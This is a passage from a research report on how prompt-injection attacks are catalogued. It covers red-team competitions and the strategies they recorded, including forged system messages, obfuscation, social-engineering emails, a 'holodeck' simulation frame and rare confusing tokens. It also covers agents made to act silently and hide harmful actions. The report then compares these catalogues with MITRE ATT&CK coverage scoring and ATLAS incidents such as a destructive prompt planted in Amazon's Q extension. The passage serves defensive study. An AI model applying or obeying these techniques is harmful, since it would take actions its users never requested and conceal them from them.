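The largest improvement in the table from He and colleagues came from teaching the model to reason, before each tool call, about whether the call follows from the user's request, rather than from a longer list. That request stays the same however an attacker rewords an injection. Their full method, RETA, combines this check with the varied attacks. It kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10%, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on two models. He and colleagues ran these tests on their own method, as the developers of earlier defenses did when they reported near-zero scores, but this time the attackers could adapt.

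Other defenses limit what an agent can do, so they don't have to recognize attacks. CaMeL plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside text, so the text can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues didn't test such systems because the attack was bound to fail in most of their scenarios. They also note that the approach suits only some tasks. An assistant that has to act on what an email says can't plan everything before opening it. *AutoPI* took injections that had beaten an unprotected model and replayed them against three other system-level defenses, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE. Between 2.6% and 8.3% of the injections still worked, even though they hadn't been adapted to the defenses. The defenses also lowered the agent's performance on ordinary tasks by 18 to 32 points.

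## What attackers contribute in open competitions

An organization that doubts its own list of attacks can invite outsiders to break the system. Since 2023, several competitions have each collected hundreds of thousands of attempts. These arrive as unsorted text, which someone still has to categorize.

### From submissions to categories

Suppose a few hundred people attack the email assistant for a prize. One player sends a forged system message ordering it to forward the meeting notes. Another sends the same message but asks for the calendar, and a third resends the first message with an extra space at the end. It isn't obvious whether the organizers should count these submissions as three attacks or one.

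Turning submissions into a taxonomy usually takes five steps:

1. Collect every attempt, together with its result and the defense it faced.
2. Remove duplicates. When Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets, 49% of the 868,374 records were exact copies. They compared texts byte by byte, so the message with the extra space would have survived.
3. Separate the request from its wrapping. The messages about the notes and the calendar become one template with a blank for the request.
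4. Label each template with the techniques it uses.
5. Merge similar labels until the list is short enough to use.

Condensing attackers' submissions into a short list of strategies loses most of the detail. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, had a language model describe up to eight strategies in every submission to a competition run by Gray Swan. A clustering program sorted the resulting 150,000-plus descriptions into nearly 1,000 groups. The model summarized each group from ten random examples, a stronger model cut the summaries down to a short list, and the researchers settled on 27 strategies after reading it. A rare trick could be lost because it fell into a large group and wasn't among the ten examples. The most common of the 27, claiming a legitimate reason for the action, applies to 51% of all attempts, which makes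 it a catch-all category.

### The games and their lists

The early competitions were puzzles in which players could attack only with text. Players in HackAPrompt had to make a model drop its assigned task, such as writing a story, and output a set phrase like "I have been PWNED". Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues (2023) report more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people in *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt*. Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023) describe an online game in *Tensor Trust*. Players wrote instructions to guard an access code, and other players tried to get in without seeing the instructions or the code. In Lakera's Gandalf, players try to extract a password. Public releases from Gandalf and a related game, Mosscap, contain about 222,000 distinct entries.

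*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a target closer to a real product, a simulated email assistant that 839 people attacked in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. They made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct. Each player wrote an email, a simulated user asked the assistant a fixed question, and the attack succeeded if the assistant sent a particular message to a particular address without setting off a detector. In the hardest scenario, the assistant also had to copy a profit forecast from another email. Players knew in general how the defenses worked and learned after each try which steps had succeeded, but they never saw the assistant's reply.

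One winning email, from "Nate", reads like a note to a colleague and never mentions an AI. Nate says that his boss is yelling at him, asks for a confirmation to go out right away, and promises pizza and beer in return.

| Competition | Defense the attacker faced | How the organizers made categories |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt | The application's own instructions | 29 techniques, from entries and earlier literature |
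| Tensor Trust | Instructions written by other players | 16 strategies, from topic modeling, which groups texts by the words they share |
| Gandalf | Instructions and classifiers | 9 techniques, sorted by how the prompt triggers a leak |
| LLMail-Inject | Marking of outside text, three kinds of detector, or all of these at once | 3 broad labels applied by a language model; 12 families that a later model drew from successful second-phase attacks |

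The resulting lists reflect the goals of the games. In three of Gandalf's nine techniques, the attacker asks for the password in a disguised form, either as a hint or a single letter, in code, or inside a story. These techniques help get a secret past a filter on the model's reply, but they are little use for making an assistant send an email. HackAPrompt's list includes "context overflow", in which the attacker adds padding to leave the model room for only a short answer. This helps when the goal is an exact phrase with nothing after it.

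According to Damianakis and Psounis, HackAPrompt's list has no class for social engineering, and none of Gandalf's nine techniques corresponds to structural spoofing, such as a forged system message. Even a huge number of attackers therefore doesn't guarantee a complete list. A game with one goal and one kind of target may give them little reason to try a technique, or the organizers may file it under another name.

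Competitions turn up attacks that a defender would be unlikely to think of. One of Tensor Trust's 16 strategies uses "artisanlib", a rare token that confuses the model. Nobody would derive that token from the parts of a defense, and people find such tokens mostly by trying odd inputs. PIAtlas covers it under meaningless strings within obfuscation, but a red team that read only the class name would never guess the token.

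### What attackers used against a defended assistant

The best evidence that attackers and benchmark authors write different attacks comes from PIAtlas. Damianakis and Psounis labeled 4,000 templates from the first phase of LLMail-Inject and compared them with the templates from 13 benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of templates in each class. One column leaves out ASB, whose near-identical templates skew the totals, and the last uses a hand-labeled sample to correct for labeling errors.

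| Class | 13 benchmarks | Without ASB | LLMail-Inject | LLMail-Inject, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | 35 | 32 | 76 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | 5 | 9 | 69 | 63 |
| Social engineering | 29 | 52 | 67 | 59 |
| Scenario framing | 14 | 24 | 4 | 5 |
| Output coercion | 8 | 15 | 12 | 13 |

The clearest difference is in obfuscation, where the gap between LLMail-Inject and the full set of benchmarks is about 59 percentage points after correction (95% interval 53 to 64). No single benchmark has obfuscation in more than 30% of its templates. The gap in structural spoofing is also large and grows slightly when ASB is excluded.

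The finding about social engineering is much weaker. Most of the apparent 37-point gap comes from ASB, which has no social engineering, and the rest is small enough that a different choice of benchmarks could erase it. Unlike social engineering, scenario framing was less common among attackers than in the benchmarks. Attackers hardly ever told the assistant that it was in a simulation or a special mode, which benchmark authors do fairly often.

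Attackers also combined more techniques. About three-quarters of the LLMail-Inject templates belong to three or more classes, compared with 24% of the benchmark templates, or about 41% when ASB is excluded. Tests that cover only one category at a time would therefore miss the typical entry in this competition.

### Whether the defenses caused the difference

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who could observe a defense relied far more on faking the source of a message and hiding the request. Their comparison can't establish that the defense caused this difference, though that is a natural reading.

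The competition had no undefended group, since each of the 40 first-phase challenges combined one of four scenarios, one of five defenses and one of two models. The sample pools all 40 challenges. It also over-represents attacks that triggered the email tool, because the templates come from about half of the labeled first-phase submissions, including every submission marked as having triggered the tool.

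Benchmark authors and contestants also differ in the settings and models they target. A message from a stressed colleague suits an inbox better than a bank's transaction log. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, one of the two models, Phi-3, was vulnerable to direct instructions, while attacks on GPT-4o-mini usually had to make the request look like part of its task. The top teams often used special tokens that mark the start of a user's turn, a form of structural spoofing aimed at the model rather than at any detector.

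Other figures from the competition do suggest that the detectors affected what people wrote. The assistant called the email tool in about 19% of the submissions that a detector caught, but in only 4% of those that went undetected. Wording that could make the assistant call the tool was apparently also easier to detect, so attackers had a reason to disguise it, even though disguised wording seemed to work less often.

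The public records show which defense each submission faced, so a better test would compare the same team's entries against different defenses. That comparison still wouldn't settle the question, because teams often perfected an attack on one challenge and reused it on others. An experiment that randomly gave some players an undefended assistant would settle it.

### A competition with the filters off

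Gray Swan's competition offers a rough comparison, because the organizers asked vendors to switch off their external filters. It is the public competition that CAISI described, and its scenarios became the IPI Arena benchmark. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts (3.2%) succeeded. Players attacked agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. The players could see the conversation up to the point of attack, and they had to get the agent to take a harmful action and not reveal it in its final reply.

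About 9% of the attempts used encoded or hidden text, and fewer than 1% used another language. Both shares are far below the 63% to 69% for obfuscation in LLMail-Inject, as expected if attackers obfuscate mainly to get past detectors. However, the categories aren't equivalent, because PIAtlas also counts an instruction as obfuscated if the attacker rewords it or writes it as data or code. Different language models also did the labeling.

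Attackers often forged structure even without filters. Thirty percent of the attempts imitated a system prompt, and 21% included invented messages from the user or assistant. Attackers seem to use these forgeries whether or not a detector is present, presumably because they work on the models themselves. This agreement between two quite different competitions is more useful than either percentage to a team deciding what to add to a benchmark.

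A strategy's popularity is a poor indicator of how well it works. Success rates varied less across the 27 strategies (1.6% to 4.3% of attempts) than across the models (0.5% to 8.5%). The average attempt combined four strategies, so each strategy's success rate partly reflects the others used with it.

The most widely successful attack came from a rarely used category. It presented the conversation as a simulation, a "holodeck" with its own control panel. One person submitted all 63 successful versions, which were nearly identical and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Only 3.4% of all attempts used a simulation, game or fictional frame. LLMail-Inject's players also rarely used scenario framing, and the common agent benchmarks leave it out. A red team that allocated tests by each category's popularity would have run very few tests of this kind.

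### Attackers outside competitions

Researchers can also study attackers by interviewing them instead of inventing a game. In *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Nanna Inie, Jonathan Stray and Leon Derczynski built an account of attacks on language models from interviews with people who carry them out. Interviews can reveal motives and half-formed ideas that never become a submission, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to discuss.

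For *"Do Anything Now"*, Shen and colleagues instead collected jailbreaks that people had shared online and grouped them into families of related prompts. Unlike contestants, the people who wrote those prompts could choose their own goals. But a public collection favors attacks that people like to share and leaves out those they keep private because they still work. Damianakis and Psounis found that all of the families that describe how a prompt works fit into the six PIAtlas classes.

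Both projects are now mainly of historical interest because they cover an earlier period, when people typed prompts into chatbots. Later work looks for injections that people have planted for AI agents to find. Damianakis and Psounis cite a 2026 scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement of a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. No organizer set the goals of these attacks. But a scan finds only what its search method recognizes, so it may miss a well-disguised injection for the same reason a filter would.

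### How competitions distort the list

Competition rules affect attackers' behavior in ways that are easy to mistake for the attackers' own preferences. In Gray Swan's competition, 44% of attempts told the agent to act silently or hide what it had done. Real attackers may well want that too, but the scoring required it. Open enrollment doesn't remove the problem. Kennedy and colleagues describe a 2024 exercise, open to any adult living in the United States, in which 457 people enrolled. The organizers still chose the three targets and what counted as a failure, such as making a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

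Abdelnabi and colleagues say they kept the goal narrow because adding more tools would have spread the players across too many challenges to collect enough attacks on each. They also tested whether the attacks worked in other settings. Texts that succeeded 58% of the time against GPT-4o as an email assistant succeeded 37% of the time against it as a simple coding agent. Paraphrased versions, with the request changed to deleting a calendar event, succeeded 45% of the time. So the wording carries over fairly well, but these tests can't reveal kinds of attack that nobody tried because the game was about email.

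Prizes encourage competitors to use whatever works first. LLMail-Inject awarded points for solving a challenge early as well as for its difficulty, so a team with one working template had good reason to reuse it before looking for another. In the second phase, the organizers blocked close paraphrases of earlier attacks to force variety. They also strengthened the defenses, and no team beat GPT-4o-mini with all of them switched on, so the competition produced no successful attacks on its strongest setup to classify.

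Most entries fail. Damianakis and Psounis count 4,381 successes (2.2%) among 196,196 distinct entries in LLMail-Inject and the earlier SaTML capture-the-flag competition, in which attackers tried to extract a secret. A table of all entries therefore mostly shows what people thought was worth trying. Restricting it to successes instead biases it toward attacks that beat the weakest models and defenses. In LLMail-Inject's first phase, teams that eventually beat the text classifier needed an average of 89 submissions, compared with 506 for those that beat the language-model judge.

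A large crowd can also have few very active members and little variety. The 50 most active of Gray Swan's 464 players accounted for about 88% of the activity. Most attacks in the public collections are in English, and attacks in other languages may be rare more because of who entered than because of what works. Organizers can correct this by recruiting people who speak other languages. Kennedy and colleagues describe a challenge run with Singapore's media regulator that covered nine countries and languages, although it looked for cultural bias rather than prompt injection.

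The final labels usually come from the organizers, who are often defenders. Microsoft researchers led LLMail-Inject, and the prize-winning entrants who co-wrote its paper include staff of the security company Trend Micro. Staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, Meta and other AI companies helped design Gray Swan's scenarios. A taxonomy crowdsourced from attackers can therefore contain outsiders' text under headings a defender chose.

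The three broad labels in LLMail-Inject are direct instruction, obfuscation and social engineering. There is no label for structural spoofing, which Damianakis and Psounis found in 76% of the templates they sampled. They could find this only because Abdelnabi and colleagues had released every submission. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 successful attacks but shared the full dataset only with the British and American government institutes, so most outsiders can't check what their 27 strategies leave out.

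## What security teams learned from MITRE ATT&CK

MITRE writes ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional computer intrusions, from the attacker's point of view and bases it mainly on reports of what intruders did to real organizations. That should help it avoid the flaws that come from listing attacks as defenders see them. Since MITRE released it publicly in 2015, however, security companies have turned coverage of the catalogue into a score.

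### Tactics, techniques and procedures

*MITRE ATT&CK*, the project's design paper (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), describes a hierarchy that runs from an intruder's goals down to the exact commands. The table breaks down one of its examples, in which the hacking group APT28 steals login credentials from a Windows computer.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Why the intruder acts | To get credentials |
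| Technique | How the intruder does it | Copying credentials out of the operating system |
| Sub-technique | A narrower version of the technique | Reading the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that checks logins |
| Procedure | What a particular attacker does | APT28 uses PowerShell, a Windows command tool, to insert code into LSASS and copy credentials from its memory |

MITRE created the first version of ATT&CK in 2013 for exercises on a closely monitored part of its own corporate network. One team imitated known intruders, another tried to detect them, and both worked from the same list. ATT&CK has therefore always served defenders, even though its categories describe what attackers do. Strom and colleagues argue that the attacker's perspective gives analysts context they don't get from an alert alone. The first public version had 96 techniques under nine tactics, and by version 11,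 in 2022, it had 191 techniques under 14 tactics.

### How MITRE admits a technique

MITRE collects candidate techniques for ATT&CK from threat reports, conference talks, blogs, malware samples and outside contributors. It prefers techniques publicly reported in real intrusions. It also accepts private reports that intruders have used a publicly known method and, at its discretion, circumstantial evidence of use. It may add a newly published red-team method that no intruder is known to have used, if intruders seem likely to adopt it.

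MITRE then decides whether the behavior needs its own entry by comparing its purpose, steps, users and requirements with those of existing techniques. It also asks whether defenders would need a different way to detect or prevent it. Process injection, in which an intruder hides code inside a legitimate running program, has its own entry partly because related methods give defenders different chances to catch them. MITRE treats SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a badly secured web form, as one way of exploiting a public-facing application rather than as a separate technique.

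Defenses thus help set the boundaries between techniques even in a list written from the attacker's side. But MITRE is more lenient than Damianakis and Psounis, who require a distinct defense for any new class in PIAtlas. MITRE can list an attack with no known defense, and its rule is to note in the entry that nobody knows how to detect or prevent it.

Despite these rules, ATT&CK had no tactic for destroying data or disrupting systems until 2019, because its tactics had developed around intruders who steal information. MITRE added the Impact tactic after a rise in targeted ransomware, disk-wiping attacks and large denial-of-service attacks. The grid of Iyer and colleagues had a row for such attacks from the start, taken from the STRIDE checklist. A taxonomy that starts from real attackers can miss attacks that a more abstract list would have included.

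### Which intrusions become reports

According to Strom and colleagues, organizations don't publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover. Undiscovered incidents can't be reported at all, so ATT&CK is less likely to include a technique that evades monitoring than one that is easy to detect. ATT&CK also has much less data on Linux and Mac computers than on Windows, because fewer reports describe persistent intruders on those systems. Intruders may prefer Windows, or defenders may watch it more closely.

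The reports also reflect their writers' biases. Security vendors' blogs are a common source, and a vendor mostly sees attacks on its own customers, through its own sensors. Victims that can't afford vendors' products or want to avoid publicity probably contribute little. MITRE also rejects leaked and classified material, so that readers can check its sources.

Vendor reports probably overrepresent new techniques, because a vendor has more reason to write about new malware than about another routine password theft. The number of reports on a technique is therefore a poor guide to how often intruders use it. Yet ATT&CK may also lack very recent methods. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) reports that MITRE staff warned of this gap, which arises because ATT&CK includes only information that people have repeatedly verified.

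MITRE tries to compensate by considering private and circumstantial evidence. But nearly everything in ATT&CK still depends on a defender or researcher noticing it and deciding to write about it.

### What detection products cover

Virkud and colleagues studied endpoint detection products, which monitor an organization's computers and raise an alert when activity matches a rule. Rule writers usually tag each rule with one or more ATT&CK techniques. A product's coverage is the share of techniques for which it has at least one rule, even if no one has tested that rule against an attack.

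In October 2022, the researchers took a snapshot of the rules from three commercial products, Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic. They also examined Sigma, a public collection with hundreds of contributors. The table shows how many of the 191 techniques in ATT&CK version 11 each set covered, first with all its rules and then without those its developers rated less important.

| Rule set | Tagged rules | Coverage, all rules | Medium and higher | High and higher | Rating used |
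|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 55% | 52% | 46% | Severity |
| Splunk | 911 | 52% | 43% | 25% | Risk |
| Elastic | 473 | 48% | 42% | 26% | Risk |
| Sigma | 2,195 | 79% | 74% | 62% | Criticality |

Coverage fell by about half for Splunk and Elastic when Virkud and colleagues kept only the high-risk rules. Carbon Black's smaller drop isn't directly comparable because its rules have a severity rating but no risk rating. Severity measures how much damage an attack could do, while risk also accounts for how likely an alert is to indicate a real attack.

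For example, one Splunk rule fires whenever anyone uses curl or wget, two common tools for downloading files. Splunk gives it a risk score of 1 out of 100 because administrators run these tools all the time. Without the filter, this rule alone can be enough for a technique to count as covered.

The number of rules per technique also varied widely. Carbon Black had 142 rules for one technique, in which intruders use trusted Windows programs to run malicious code. But in each of the three products, 19 to 25 techniques had only one rule, and more than half of the covered techniques had five or fewer.

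Opening rule writing to a crowd let Sigma cover many more techniques than the vendors did, but its priorities were similar to theirs. When the researchers ranked techniques by their share of the rules, Sigma's ranking had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.79 with each commercial one, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Sigma's contributors are defenders who write detection rules, though, and outsiders trying to break in might have chosen different priorities.

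These figures are four years old and vendors often revise their rules, so the figures are a poor basis for choosing a product today. They are more useful as evidence of what a coverage figure can leave out.

### Techniques without a rule

None of the three commercial products had a rule for 53 of the 191 techniques (28%). Virkud and colleagues read ATT&CK's descriptions of these techniques and found three main reasons:

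- **No effective way to detect the technique.** This applied to 21 techniques, including one in which malware checks that it has reached its intended target before it runs. For 14 of them, MITRE itself warns that the suggested detection method doesn't work well.
- **A target the product can't monitor.** Thirteen techniques involve infrastructure other than the monitored computers, and eight involve third parties. An intruder who studies a company's social media accounts, for example, never touches its computers.
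- **Dependence on the customer's own systems.** Nine techniques, such as stealing access tokens from particular applications, require knowledge of what each customer runs.

Some techniques had more than one of these problems. Others had descriptions too vague to turn into a rule, and the researchers could find no reason for two of them. They inferred the reasons from the text without asking the vendors, who may have had different reasons.

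A vendor could fill many of these gaps with rules that raise too many false alarms. One of the techniques is searching the victim's own website for useful information, and a rule for it would mostly flag ordinary visitors. Strom and colleagues give the example of ipconfig, a Windows command that displays network settings. Intruders use it to learn about a network, but technicians also use it to fix connections, so an alert for every use would be excessive. Strom and colleagues call coverage of every technique unrealistic and say that it may be enough to record some actions without raising an alert.

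A gap in a product's coverage is therefore not necessarily a mistake. The customer still needs to know about it, because the uncovered attack may work and another defense has to deal with it.

### One rule for a whole technique

A filled place can be more misleading than an empty one. Virkud and colleagues quote a Carbon Black rule that fires when three conditions hold:

1. The running program is wevtutil.exe, a Windows tool for managing event logs.
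2. The command includes an option beginning with "cl", which clears a log.
3. The command doesn't match either of two known harmless uses.

Carbon Black tags this rule with Indicator Removal, the technique of destroying evidence of an intrusion. That technique also includes deleting files to avoid detection, but an intruder who deletes the malware after using it and leaves the event logs alone won't trigger the rule. An intruder who clears the logs with another tool won't trigger it either. Renaming wevtutil.exe might also evade the rule, since it checks the program's current name, whereas a Splunk rule quoted in the same study also checks the original file name.

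A product with only this rule would count as covering Indicator Removal. Carbon Black may well have other rules for the technique, but its coverage figure would be the same without them. Strom and colleagues therefore say that anyone who maps defenses to ATT&CK should be able to explain which procedures they cover. They add that nobody can expect to cover all of a technique's procedures, because many are unknown in advance.

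AI benchmarks have the same weakness, since a single attack method could partly cover a whole cell in the audit by Iyer and colleagues.

### The same behavior under different labels

Coverage figures from two products are comparable only if the vendors apply ATT&CK technique labels in the same way. Virkud and colleagues found 37 specific threats, such as hacking groups, pieces of malware or software flaws, named in the rule descriptions of at least two commercial products. For 19 of these threats, no two products shared a technique label. Across all 37, the products agreed on only 37 of 296 labels (12.5%).

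That figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency, because two vendors may have written rules for different parts of a hacking group's behavior. For example, the products agreed on none of their 14 technique labels for the group FIN7, but some of those labels may correctly describe different actions.

Closely matching rules are better evidence, though the study has only a handful of examples. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup.exe, a tool that looks up internet addresses, though Splunk's included one extra option. Elastic labeled the behavior as command and control, meaning the intruder was communicating with a machine under attack, while Splunk labeled it as exfiltration, or stealing data. Both labels are reasonable, since the tool can serve either purpose. But an analyst's conclusion about what the intruder wanted could depend on which product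 the company had bought.

The two products would catch nearly the same activity but get credit for different techniques. One MITRE staff member told the researchers that such diversity in labels might even be a good thing. That is fair if the labels are meant to help an experienced analyst understand an alert, but those differences make coverage scores unreliable for comparing products.

AI taxonomies could have the same problem once several companies use them. Iyer and colleagues' annotators mostly agreed with each other, but they were working on one project. Vendors that each label their own products may agree much less often.

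### One test, three scores

MITRE also tests security products, in what it calls the ATT&CK Evaluations. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes how these tests have worked since 2018. MITRE chooses one or more known hacking groups, recreates their typical attacks in a controlled network and runs them against products whose vendors have volunteered. For each step, it records whether the product detected nothing, only logged the event or flagged it as malicious. If the product flagged it, MITRE also notes whether the product identified the tactic or technique.

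CrowdStrike advertised 100% detection coverage in an ATT&CK evaluation round that imitated the groups Carbanak and FIN7. The claim referred to 20 broad steps, which consisted of 174 substeps. Shen and colleagues examined the substeps and found that coverage was incomplete.

| Measure of success | CrowdStrike's result |
|---|---|
| Broad steps detected, as advertised | 20 of 20 (100%) |
| Substeps the product recorded | 152 of 174 (87%) |
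| Substeps for which it raised an alarm | 64 of 174 (37%) |

The 37% isn't necessarily bad, because some substeps look like ordinary activity and alerting on each one would overwhelm analysts. But a buyer who sees only the 100% can't tell that the product missed 22 substeps entirely.

This kind of advertising is common. Virkud and colleagues found 19 vendors that used ATT&CK in their marketing, and 12 of those advertisements cited the Evaluations. Microsoft, for instance, advertised "100% protection". The research firm Forrester objected to such claims about the 2024 round in *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. One reason is that some of the techniques can be harmless. During the test, MITRE generated innocent background activity with AppleScript, a Mac scripting tool covered by one of them. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek added that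 vendors claiming 100% had probably shown only their best results, used unrealistic settings or treated the test as a competition.

MITRE doesn't rank the vendors, and its guidance warns users not to shout "Bingo" when they cover a technique. Even so, a company that assesses cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its clients took 90% coverage to mean "90% secure".

Even an attacker-side taxonomy can therefore give a distorted picture when defenders turn it into a score. The evidence for this is strong for vendors' advertising but weaker for their products, which have no rules for about half of the techniques. Vendors would probably have covered more techniques if they had designed their rules mainly to raise coverage.

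### Vendors leave the Evaluations

Three large vendors withdrew from MITRE's 2025 evaluations, Microsoft in June and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks in September. All three said they wanted to concentrate on product development, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, acknowledged that taking part requires a lot of resources, that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year, and that a forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives had lapsed.

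Industry critics were harsher. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, said the tests had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on publicity instead of better security. CrowdStrike still took part in the 2025 tests.

In 2024, MITRE began recording how many alerts each product raised, which made noisy products easier to spot. In 2025, it shifted the scoring toward alerts that give analysts useful context. These changes should make it harder to get a perfect score by flagging everything, but they may also have made the test less attractive to vendors that already had a perfect score to advertise. When Palo Alto Networks (2025) announced that it was leaving, it also boasted of "100% technique-level detections" in the previous two rounds. It isn't clear from the public statements whether the vendors left because the test had become a distraction or because they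 feared a worse result.

Participation in MITRE's tests fell from about 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. In February 2026, MITRE set up an advisory council for ATT&CK and invited vendors to help shape the next round of tests. In September, the British testing company SE Labs announced a rival program called PIVOT, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have joined, and SE Labs expects to publish results in January 2027.

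PIVOT's testers follow each attack from beginning to end, so they can tell whether a product stopped an intruder before serious harm or only noticed the intruder. A count of detected techniques doesn't show this difference. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before publication. But the testers imitate known hacking groups, so gaps in what people know and report about those groups still limit PIVOT.

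### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

MITRE has extended its approach to AI with ATLAS, but marking a technique "covered" or "not covered" loses more information about a language model than about a detection rule. The wevtutil rule produces the same result whenever it receives the same command. If a tester confirms that it works, that finding holds until someone changes the rule or the system around it. The email assistant may ignore a forged system message nine times and follow it the tenth, which is why CAISI's attacks succeeded more often when repeated.

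Attackers can vary a prompt more freely than an intrusion. Virkud and colleagues say that even a conventional technique may have an unlimited number of procedures. But an intruder clearing a Windows log still has to make Windows clear it, and a defender can watch the log itself as well as the commands that might affect it. The planted email only has to get the model to act on it, and countless wordings might do that, so no list of its procedures could be complete. Two phrasings that look equivalent to a person may also have very different effects on the model.

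AI testers can measure coverage better than security teams can. The coverage that Virkud and colleagues measured shows only that a detection rule exists, whereas a benchmark category contains attacks that someone can run. MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations also run attacks, but each round imitates only a few hacking groups and takes 12 to 15 MITRE staff. An AI red team can automatically send thousands of variants to a model and report how often each kind succeeds. The results won't reveal attacks outside the team's list, but they measure coverage of the listed attacks much better than a filled cell in the ATT&CK matrix does.

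## What AI incident records add and miss

An attack on a deployed system is good evidence about a taxonomy's coverage because the red team didn't choose it. If the attack's method doesn't fit any category, the taxonomy is incomplete. But an attack can improve a taxonomy only after someone notices it, writes about it and classifies it, and many of the best-known "incidents" in AI security are researchers' demonstrations.

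### From an event to a category

On July 13, 2025, the GitHub user lkmanka58 added malicious code to Amazon's Q extension, which puts an AI agent inside a code editor. The code was meant to start the agent with a prompt to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the extension with this code on July 17, identified the problem on July 23 and had replaced that version by July 25. It published a security bulletin, and its investigation found that a syntax error had kept the code from running. In January 2026, MITRE (2026) added the episode to ATLAS as a case study.

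An incident enters MITRE's catalogue after it has been detected, disclosed, investigated and coded. Coding means splitting an event into steps and labeling each one. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users, some of whom taught it racist language. MITRE files the users' access to Tay's training data under Initial Access, their repeated messages under Persistence and the resulting damage to Tay under Impact. Contributors can propose a new technique if no existing one fits.

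The planted email could go unrecorded at any of these stages. The employee may never learn that the assistant sent her meeting notes to a stranger. If she does, her company may not report it, or may not have logged what the assistant read. MITRE might also file the case under a technique so broad that the record omits the stranger's wording.

### Incidents and exercises in ATLAS

Fourteen of the 16 tactics in ATLAS match ones in ATT&CK. The other two cover getting access to a model and preparing an attack on it. ATLAS had 33 case studies in October 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), and 68 in the July 2026 release. Much of the recent growth came from a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) credit the project with helping to add or update more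 than 45 techniques and 20 case studies. The project also moved ATLAS to monthly releases.

Readers can now filter techniques by maturity. A technique is "Feasible" if it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" if a red team has made it work on a realistic system, and "Realized" if a real attacker has used it.

MITRE also labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. Of the 52 newest, which include nearly all the cases about chatbots and agents, 13 are incidents and 39 are exercises. Exercises would make up most of the catalogue even if all 16 older cases were incidents, so the ATLAS taxonomy is only partly based on incidents. MITRE describes its sources as both real attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, but it is easy to overlook the demonstrations. For example, EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, described all 57 case studies then in ATLAS as "real-world".

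The table lists the 13 incidents. Event dates come from MITRE's records and mark either the start of an attack or the first report of it.

| Incident | What the attackers did | Reporter | Event | Added to ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID.me fraud | Fooled a face check with wigs and fake licenses | ID.me | Oct 2020 | Oct 2023 |
| Phishing sites | Altered brand logos to get past image classifiers | Norton | Dec 2022 | Sept 2025 |
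| ShadowRay | Took over exposed servers that run AI workloads | Oligo | Sept 2023 | Mar 2025 |
| LLMjacking | Used stolen cloud credentials to give criminals access to models | Sysdig | May 2024 | Apr 2025 |
| ProKYC | Sold a deepfake tool for beating identity checks | Cato Networks | Oct 2024 | Nov 2025 |
| Storm-2139 | Used stolen credentials and jailbreak tools to make illicit images | Microsoft | Dec 2024 | June 2026 |
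| Malicious models | Hid malware in model files on Hugging Face, a public repository | ReversingLabs | 2025 | Apr 2025 |
| LAMEHUG | Wrote malware that got its commands from a language model | CERT-UA (Ukraine) | June 2025 | Dec 2025 |
| Skynet | Put a prompt in malware to fool AI malware detectors | Check Point | June 2025 | Dec 2025 |
| SesameOp | Controlled malware through OpenAI's programming interface | Microsoft | July 2025 | Dec 2025 |
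| Amazon Q | Put a destructive prompt in a coding extension | Amazon | July 2025 | Jan 2026 |
| Postmark | Published a fake email tool that copied messages to the attacker | Koi | Sept 2025 | Mar 2026 |
| Claude distillation | Sent mass queries to copy a model's abilities | Anthropic | Feb 2026 | Mar 2026 |

Attackers planted instructions for someone else's AI system in only two of the 13, Skynet and Amazon Q. Neither attempt is known to have worked. The Amazon code had a syntax error, and Skynet's prompt failed on the models Check Point tried. By contrast, about two-thirds of the 39 exercises involve prompt injection.

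Attackers may use prompt injection much more than these counts suggest. An assistant that obeys a planted email may seem to be working normally, whereas malware leaves a file that investigators can examine. But the incidents show that attackers can also succeed without prompt injection. The Postmark attacker published a harmless tool for connecting AI agents to an email service and waited until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week. A later version added the attacker's address to the BCC line of every email the tool sent. This steals email more dependably than persuading an assistant to forward it, and a taxonomy of injection wording would not include it.

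### What counts as an incident

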